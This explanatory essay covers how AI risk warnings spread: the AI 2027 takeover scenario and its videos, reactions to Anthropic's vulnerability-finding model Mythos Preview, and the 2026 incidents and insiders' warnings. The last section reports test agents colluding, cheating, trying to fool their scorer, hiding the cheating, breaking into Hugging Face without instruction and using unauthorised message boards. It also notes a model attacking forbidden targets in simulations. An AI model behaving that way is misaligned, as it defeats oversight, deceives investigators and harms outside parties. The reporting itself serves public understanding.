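The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. Kasperson and colleagues list resignations "in conscience" among the events with potentially high signal value, since people may conclude that managers are hiding a risk. Kokotajlo's resignation therefore made the scenario somewhat persuasive before anyone had read its argument.

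The summary on the AI 2027 website called the scenario a "best guess" about what superhuman AI would do to the world. Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, copied the summary there with a strong recommendation, asking people to share it with newcomers and sceptics and requesting good critiques. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post in co-author Scott Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, presented the scenario through a forecast that Kokotajlo had written in 2021. The post acknowledged errors in that forecast but argued that it read like a slightly garbled history of the four years that followed. A good record is a fair reason to read a forecaster's next prediction, but it is weak evidence that a much bolder one will come true.

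The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* describes the first few weeks after the scenario's release. An interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew 166,000 views, in addition to the website's visitors. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also appeared on *The New York Times*'s technology podcast and on the conservative host Glenn Beck's programme, so the scenario quickly reached audiences with very different politics.

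The scenario's emphasis began to shift almost immediately as commentators discussed it. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova mostly summarised it on their podcast, but their main criticism was about whether AI could manipulate people. The AI Futures Project replied that it had tried not to make the story depend on manipulation, and that its overall forecast would hold without it. One YouTuber went through the scenario page by page without giving an opinion and received 575 comments. Another praised it but thought it did not go far enough.

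Probability is particularly hard to preserve in a story, because a story has to follow a single path and even the most likely path may be improbable. The title contains a year, but the group's median forecast was later than the date it thought most likely, partly because many different shocks could delay AI. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. A writer choosing the most likely course of events would leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will happen.

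Specialists made the most searching criticisms. Peter Johnson found that one of the forecasting models included such steep acceleration that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to human-level AI within a few years. The group admitted that this part was "quick-and-dirty" and that it should have made the part's influence clearer, but said a different model had mattered more to its conclusions. Steve Newman objected that the scenario fits about a hundred years of research into roughly one, which requires nearly every part of the research process to speed up enormously.

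Other readers questioned the plot. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back when people are about to catch it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and offered several possible explanations, including that the system might be excellent at AI research but poor at company politics. Such exchanges can expose a weak assumption, but the general argument that AI could take over doesn't depend on how gripping or consistent one plot is.

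### From text to video

In July 2025 the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours released a video about the AI 2027 scenario. Its article *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) announced the video in a newsletter with over 500,000 subscribers and said it was time for "the broader public to enter the conversation". The video's makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views.

The available figures on reach count different things:

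| Version of the story | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original website, first few weeks | almost 1 million | visitors |
| Dwarkesh Patel interview, first few weeks | 166,000 | views |
| 80,000 Hours newsletter, July 2025 | over 500,000 | subscribers, whether or not they opened it |
| 80,000 Hours video, by March 2026 | over 10 million | views, however short |

The video has a new title, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. Its makers repeatedly tested titles and preview images on YouTube and considered this crucial to its success. Such tests identify the wording that attracts the most viewers, which may not be the fairest summary.

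The opening also endorses the scenario. The narrator attributes the claim that AI will outdo the Industrial Revolution to *AI 2027*, but he calls the scenario "thoroughly researched" and its writers a "thoroughly impressive group". He then lists developments that Kokotajlo had predicted correctly, such as the rise of chatbots and US controls on chip exports. The presenter is a former actor, the director comes from film, and the video looks much more expensive than most on YouTube. Kasperson and colleagues had this kind of drama in mind, although in their example it came from reports of a possible explosion at a real reactor.

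In March 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that its first two videos had been "circling around the central message" and that it now wanted to go through a whole argument for existential risk from loss of control. So by 80,000 Hours' own account, its video with more than 10 million views had made a takeover story familiar without setting out the full case for it. Critics also complained that the video gave too little warning of how much the forecast depended on its writers' judgement.

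YouTube itself was an important amplification station, of a type that did not exist in 1988. Only about 4% of the video's traffic came from other sites. Many of the first viewers came from the newsletter, yet the share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose over time. YouTube had apparently found people who were more interested than the subscribers.

Unlike a newspaper in 1988, which printed the same front page for every reader, a recommendation system chooses the audience for each message. Of the viewers who clicked either "like" or "dislike" on the video, 97% clicked "like", but YouTube had shown it mainly to people it predicted would watch, so the figure is a poor guide to what other people would think of it.

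### A takeover story becomes a story about China

US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Rivalry with China was already part of the original plot, not something Vance added. But the story can support opposite conclusions, since a reader who focuses on the disloyal AI may want both countries to slow down, while one who focuses on the race may want America to hurry. Some critics complained that the second reading had become the usual one. The complaint is plausible, but a single interview can't show how most readers took the story, or whether it changed Vance's mind.

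In *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, an October 2026 Reuters report published by CNA, Kokotajlo calls falling behind China in the AI race an important concern but says it is not "top of mind for most Americans, nor should it be". He considers threats to jobs, health and safety more pressing.

Jedlička argues that rival interpretations of AI matter politically when they produce coalitions, demands and collective action. The history of *AI 2027* shows how this could happen without anyone misquoting the text, because each audience only has to remember the part that is relevant to a decision it already faces.

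### A book and a chatbot scandal

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind Soares's Harvard talk, came out in September 2025. The third long video from 80,000 Hours, released in March 2026, adapts the book's central fictional scenario. The presenter interviewed Soares for five hours, but the video includes only part of the conversation.

This retelling was more dramatic than the book, but also more balanced. The makers interviewed a member of Congress, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and Dwarkesh Patel. The interviewees held a range of views on the book, and the makers explained where they disagreed with it too.

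The chain of cause and effect was harder to preserve in the video. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum praised the production but couldn't tell how Sable, the AI in the story, stopped its competitors, or why it then caused human extinction. Another thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the makers had tested it on one. Two comments are very little evidence, but forum users probably know more about the subject than most people, so a viewer new to it could easily have been just as confused.

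The channel's second video was about a real event in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It had passed 3 million views by March 2026, less than a third as many as the takeover scenario. Viewers watched more of it on average (35%, against 29% for the scenario), but a smaller share of its traffic came from outside YouTube (1.1%, against 4%). The makers also noticed that people shared the scenario more in group chats and on social media.

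Comparing these two videos cannot establish that fiction spreads better than fact, because they differed in other ways that may have affected their reach. The scenario video came out three months earlier and benefited from being the first from a new channel. The Grok video also dealt with Elon Musk, and some viewers found it too hard on him while others found it too soft.

### Podcasts, news and posts

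Even in long podcasts, speakers leave much of their reasoning unstated. In the Lex Fridman interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, guests reached 1,943 conclusions about AI, including 209 about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. People who follow AI mainly through this podcast would therefore hear more about existential risk than about jobs. Existential risk was also the topic on which guests were most divided.

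A typical conclusion rested on about five premises, and 76% of conclusions depended on at least one that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts but left out about a third of their claims about cause and effect, so a listener is more likely to hear what will happen than how it would come about. Language models in the study inferred the unstated premises, so these percentages depend partly on what the models inferred.

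Pessimistic conclusions needed slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 versus 5.47). A thirty-second clip from either side has little room for six premises. If the editor keeps only the conclusion and the most striking forecast, viewers have to supply the rest of the argument themselves, perhaps from films.

Kasperson and colleagues noted in 1988 that news media give disproportionate coverage to rare or dramatic risks, and that people's estimates of the main causes of death follow this coverage. By 2025, several studies had found a sharp increase in news about AI, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). But research on AI coverage had mostly mapped its general themes and tone without looking at risks in particular. The increase in AI news could consist largely of stories about product launches and share prices, so it is not evidence that news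 about takeover increased equally.

Posts on social media can multiply even faster than news stories. After doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States in 2014, Twitter posts about the disease rose from about 100 to 6,000 a minute, as Jagiello and Hills recount, and soon included false claims about how it spread. Such a jump shows that an event has caught people's attention, but the count includes jokes, corrections and arguments as well as expressions of fear.

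### Why views are not beliefs

View counts overstate how many people have heard a video's full argument. By December 2025, the video about *AI 2027* had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, or about nine and a half minutes per view, which was 29% of its length. Leaving aside replays of parts of the video, at most 29% of views can have lasted to the end, so more than 6 million stopped early. Some people will also have watched more than once.

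Counting staff time, the video cost about $160,000, or 11 cents per hour watched. Its makers had no good data on who was watching or whether it changed anyone's behaviour. They guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website, a hundredfold range that reflects how uncertain they were.

National polls can't show whether a year of videos, books and warnings about AI persuaded anyone. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that CNA reports, 62% of American voters said AI could get out of control and threaten the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

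The video's 10 million views could not have shifted American opinion enough for an ordinary poll to detect. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so if each view had come from a different American adult, the video would have reached about 4% of them. If 38% of those viewers had not already agreed that AI might get out of control, and the video had convinced all of them, the national figure would have risen by about 1.4 points. The real effect must have been smaller, since many viewers live elsewhere and few people change their minds after a ten-minute video.

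Ordinary news reaches far more people than takeover videos do. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 69% of American adults said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Taken literally, that is about 185 million people. Even if the true figure were half that, it would be many times the audience of any takeover video.

The figure could well be too high. People like to appear informed, the question included a description of the news, and "followed" could mean anything from reading several articles to glimpsing a headline. Most participants in the August dial tests had not heard of the break-in at Hugging Face, although that was a different story at an earlier date. Pollsters could check for exaggeration by including an invented news item and counting the people who claim to have followed it.

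People can also follow news about a slowdown without hearing a takeover scenario. A report that company leaders want to slow down may not explain how AI could gain power over people, and sceptics may follow such reports as closely as believers do. The 69% figure is best read as an upper limit on how far this one piece of news had spread, and it doesn't measure how many people accepted the leaders' reasons.

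Kokotajlo's group did not expect wide attention to make AI a leading public concern. It predicted that in 2027, even with AI systems capable of advanced hacking, only 4% of Americans would name AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. The group reasoned that AI's most frightening abilities would remain secret, and that the Gallup figure is hard to move, since only 1% had recently named climate change though many more people worry about it.

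## Reactions to an AI model that finds software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model that it would not release to the public because it was too good at hacking. Unlike most earlier warnings, which had been forecasts or fiction, the announcement concerned an existing system, so outsiders could test some of the claims and watch what happened afterwards.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every leading operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

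Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and offered participants up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. In June it began extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it let other security professionals apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

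### What the counts mean

In an update of 22 May, Anthropic broke down the results of its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
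| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, repaired | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. About one in ten of the reported flaws they checked was not real, and more than a third were either not real or less serious than the model had rated them. If the 4,450 unchecked reports are equally reliable, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate would be too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

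The Glasswing partners separately counted more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The claim of "thousands" therefore seems to have been accurate, but these are counts of vulnerabilities, not of working attacks.

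### Columnists, officials and security specialists

The columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his coverage of the war with Iran to write about the model in the *New York Times*. He called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". He wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country could hack any major infrastructure.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that the ability to find software flaws was not new. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities researchers gave it. Anthropic had said Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown ones. On a standard cybersecurity test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport considered solid incremental progress.

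The same scores look more impressive as failure rates, because the new model failed about half as often (16.9% against 33.4%). Another of Anthropic's tests showed a much larger jump. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* recounts that Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, against two for the previous flagship model. But the security researcher Philo Groves pointed out that the attack on Firefox worked only with some common protections switched off and built on flaws Opus had already found.

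Newport took Groves's point from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models who had collected specialists' objections to the announcement. Marcus also repeated a claim that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. That claim became the most popular argument against Anthropic.

Governments were more alarmed. Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that officials in several countries had met banks to assess the risks. By early May the White House was considering rules on how developers release new models after safety testing. Meanwhile, banks' technical staff were repairing scores of weaknesses.

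Many security specialists thought the officials had misunderstood the problem. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, told Reuters that the model was "a real technical advance" but that the response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. David Lindner of Contrast Security said his profession had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities and already had a backlog of unfixed ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*). But Zach Lewis, who heads security at a health sciences university in St. Louis, worried that people who knew nothing about software could use AI agents to carry out attacks.

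The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but complained that it had shown the public only a "highlight reel". Outsiders could not tell how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic's May figures partly addressed this, but left out any false reports that the model had discarded before the count. Schneier and Lie also objected to a private company deciding which critical systems got protection first. They called for independent audits and mandatory publication of performance figures.

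Some of these people were answering different questions. Friedman described what might happen if everyone had the model, Newport asked whether the ability was new, and Evans doubted that it would quickly change real attacks. An ability can have existed for years, improved sharply in 2026 and still not have led to mass attacks by May.

### Whether cheap models found the same flaws

The claim about small models came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE gave eight small or inexpensive models code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out most of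 it, and one called the code "robust".

The small models' task differed from Mythos Preview's. AISLE had already cut out the relevant code for them and often added hints about what to consider, while Mythos Preview had to find that code among everything else. Fort acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search for them. Cheap models could then check everything, and this wider coverage would make up for their weaker skills.

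False alarms are a serious obstacle to this plan. After a reader raised the problem, AISLE tested six models on the FreeBSD code before and after its repair, running each model three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* took this as a sign that the models were very bad at recognising safe code.

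If one piece of code in 1,000 contained a serious flaw, a model that caught every flaw but also flagged two-thirds of the safe pieces would give 666 false warnings for each correct one. The rate of false warnings on ordinary code may be quite different, since AISLE tested only one repaired function. One model gave no false warnings in its three runs, but a model that was wrong 60% of the time would still get that result in about one of every 16 sets of three runs.

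Another firm, Vidoc, also got uneven results with existing models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three of Vidoc's attempts and GPT-5.4 in none.

AISLE has better evidence in its own record. Using models from several developers, it had found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, including all 12 in one security update of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. So finding serious unknown flaws in important software did not require Mythos Preview, though it may have made the work much easier. One researcher with early access told Reuters that Mythos Preview found more than older models did, even when given less detailed instructions.

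AISLE has a commercial interest in the argument too. Its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* uses the experiment to promote specialised systems over the biggest general models.

Someone following the debate could easily have counted this one experiment as three or four independent confirmations. Newport listed findings by the chief executive of Hugging Face and by Fort separately, until a reader pointed out that the chief executive had been quoting AISLE. Schneier and Lie also cited AISLE.

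None of this addresses Anthropic's main reason for holding the model back. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers write that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Fort agrees that this ability set Mythos Preview apart, though he expects that small models would come closer with proper tools.

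### From a flaw to mass harm

Finding a flaw is only a first step for both attackers and defenders. Defenders still have to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it.

By 22 May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 14%. This figure understates their speed because many reports were recent, the usual deadline before publication is 90 days, and Anthropic may have missed repairs that nobody announced. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that scanned their own code did better, repairing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7.

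How much time defenders have depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model. Lindner predicted in April that China would have one in five or six months and that an open-source version would follow within a year or two. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the 4-to-7-month gap held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. Safeguards on such a model offer little protection, because its users can remove them.

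The writer Drew Breunig noticed that AI models did better in AISI's tests the more computing they used. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes his conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. This is too pessimistic about widely used software, because a single repair protects everyone who installs it and many defenders can share the cost. It is more worrying for a hospital or small bank with software that nobody else uses. Schneier and Lie expect Mythos Preview to be weaker on such systems without help, but think an attacker who knows the systems well could provide it.

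Attackers often don't need new flaws. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Reuters that some ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, already take less than an hour and that most threats don't involve AI. Lindner said criminals can impersonate an employee's boss. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began in one of four familiar ways. Two of the four, phishing and the misuse of real accounts, need no software flaw.

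An AI model that is better at finding software flaws does not automatically lead to mass harm, but it could make harm more frequent by helping attackers do what they already do faster. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

### What the British tests measured

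AISI had its own access to Mythos Preview, so it could check Anthropic's claims without relying on Anthropic's examples. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test separate skills. To see whether a model could combine them, AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack step by step:

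| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
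| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. But the network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that it was unclear whether it could attack well-defended ones.

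AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower are stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

AISI also measured how quickly models were improving, based on the length of the tasks they could complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and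 both models solved nearly all of them.

GPT-5.5's results undermine the idea that Anthropic had something unique. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% in a later comparison on AISI's expert tasks, a difference within the margin of error. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Sceptics could conclude that the fuss over Mythos Preview was excessive. The results also mean that restricting one model could not contain the ability for long.

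The objection that the ranges were too easy applies less to Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having much stronger protection and no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of that result would be less than 5%. A typical run took 15 hours and cost $168.

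The network still lacked people watching for an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one set of Windows protections, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

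Other testers found similar progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test that the security firm Irregular ran with OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests all measure what a model can do when told to attack, not what it does without such an instruction. On the second question, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than its predecessors.

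### Reuters' verdict and the news since May

Reuters wrote on 20 May that early fears of a dramatic increase in hacking were "looking overstated". Its sources made the narrower claim that access to a model like Mythos Preview would not immediately let criminals do things they could not do before.

Only about 50 approved organisations had the model at that point, so the absence of mass attacks using it was poor evidence that wider access would be safe. On 11 May Google had already announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale.

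The narrower claim held up fairly well for the next six months. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers were using old weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

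In late November, an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI appeared to have enabled it. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some services were still offline a week later, but that benefit and pension payments continued and the department had found no evidence of lost data. Officials have not named the attackers or the AI tools, so nobody outside the investigation can judge how much difference AI made. In the same week the US National Security Agency warned that AI discoveries could threaten the encryption that protects banking and government information.

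Reuters was therefore right that a wave of attacks was not about to begin in May, but its headline proved a poor guide to where the technology was going. Within seven months, models went from completing some attacks on an undefended network to reliably breaking into a hardened one. Friedman's scenario, in which any small group can bring down major infrastructure, has not happened. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years, a forecast of serious damage but not of civilisation-wide catastrophe.

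The warning could also partly explain the quiet months. If Glasswing's partners repaired the flaws that attackers would have used, the fears would look overstated because people had acted on them. Investigators could test this by checking whether criminals tried to exploit flaws that the partners had already repaired.

### Whether the warning was marketing

Sceptics had reasons to suspect a sales pitch. Anthropic announced the model with a list of famous partners and a selection of its most impressive results. Reuters observed that the response increased both the company's stature and the perceived threat. The investor Marc Andreessen asked whether Anthropic was holding the model back because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The company had been having outages and limiting customers' use at busy times. The commentator Mo Bitar, quoted by Newport, compared Anthropic's launches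 to those of new iPhones, except that "the product is existential dread". Readers of Schneier's blog called the claims "marketing hype" and recalled that OpenAI had said much the same about GPT-2 in 2019.

Anthropic also stood to earn some revenue from the model despite restricting it, since it planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out.

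Others thought the precautions made sense regardless of their publicity value. The developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs later supported the central claim that the model was a real advance, but they do not show Anthropic's motives, since a company can profit from a true warning.

Some people who share Anthropic's fears think the announcement harmed their cause. They argue that the public has limited patience for warnings about AI, and that a company uses it up quickly by making frightening claims that it stands to gain from. They say Anthropic should have recruited its partners quietly, compared the model with competitors' models and let AISI announce the results. Anthropic's defenders reply that software makers and governments needed to know quickly, and that people generally want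 companies to disclose a hazard before they can prove it. They also doubt that determined sceptics would have believed an independent tester.

Polls in autumn 2026 showed both distrust of AI companies and fear of AI hacking, but they don't settle this argument because they can't isolate the effect of Anthropic's announcement. Many people hold both views, so an increase in the number of worried people would not prove that the publicity had worked.

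A sincere company and a cynical one may do many of the same things, so most evidence about their motives is weak. Suppose someone initially thinks the two are equally likely, and that a sincere company would hold back a dangerous model 90% of the time, while a cynical one would do so 45% of the time for the publicity. Learning that the company held the model back should then raise the probability that it is sincere only from 50% to 67%. If a shortage of computing power would have forced either company to wait, the decision isn't evidence of either motive.

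Actions that hurt a company's business are better evidence of its sincerity, such as turning away customers it could have served, or holding a model back after a competitor releases an equally capable one. Publishing failures along with successes is also good evidence. Anthropic did this poorly in April and better in May, when it reported how many flaws had turned out not to be real. A sincere company should also be willing to let outsiders choose the tests and publish the results. AISI did both, and reported in its April evaluation that Mythos Preview had failed on Cooling Tower.

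Predictions are another good test if they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic wrote in April that it would "not be long" before similar abilities spread. GPT-5.5's results supported this within weeks, but the forecast gave no date, so it would have been hard to prove wrong. In May the company set a clearer condition, saying it would release models of this class to everybody only after developing far stronger safeguards. Outside testers can check whether it meets this condition by trying to get past the safeguards before each release.

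## Reactions to the AI break-ins and insiders' warnings of 2026

The argument over Claude Mythos Preview was mainly about what a model could do if told to attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, without being told to. According to Amodei, similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. By mid-September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, the heads of several leading companies wanted AI development to slow down, and President Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

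### What the agents were after

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI's offices trying to understand the agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. In a summary of the review, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, exchanged messages and helped one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to cheat, but they thought they also had to fool the scorer because they wrongly believed it would fail any agent that had obviously cheated.

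The agents' narrow goal is a much more mundane motive than a desire for power, but it fits the idea of instrumental convergence rather well, because information, access and helpers were useful for reaching it. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts so that the group could learn more about the scorer, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own task. Still, none of the motives Greenblatt lists is a plan to hold power after the test ended.

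The agents also tried to hide their cheating, though they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Hiding it could still mislead a person investigating an incident, who may rely on the same records as an automatic scorer.

The incident makes it more plausible that AI systems may pursue a goal in harmful ways their makers never wanted, which is one part of the takeover argument. It has little bearing on whether an intelligence explosion is near. The evidence on whether people would stop such a system is mixed. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

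Nearly all the data came from one week in July, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how well its safeguards had worked and how far the agents had got. The review also could not establish what in the models' training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks outsiders would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to find out.

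Some press accounts were imprecise about the hacks. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the summer's hacks showed that AI agents "can conspire to deceive humans", a stronger claim than the reviewers made about Hugging Face. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* called the incident part of "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", so its readers would not have learned that one company's agents had attacked the other.

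### The insiders' warnings

Jacob Coxon had spent three years working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views after two days.

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Fortune noted that most had criticised OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely escaped. It was also unusual for two current employees to agree in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three, and their claims differ from one another and from Amodei's:

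| Person | Warning | Time frame | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI builders believe it could kill everyone | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | AI could kill all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Samuel Marks | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Possibly the next few years | None given |
| Dario Amodei | A swarm of agents takes over the internet | 6 to 12 months | None given |

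If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's estimate would mean a chance of at least 1% a year. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that the estimate is his own, not the company's. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for making it reliably do what people intend. Coxon was worried about future systems, not today's chatbots.

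Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. An anonymous survey of staff could test this fairly easily, but three people who chose to speak cannot establish it. *Axios* admitted that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* questioned Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous, citing a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal.

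Amodei's essay followed on 12 September and links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a letter of that name. He proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did.

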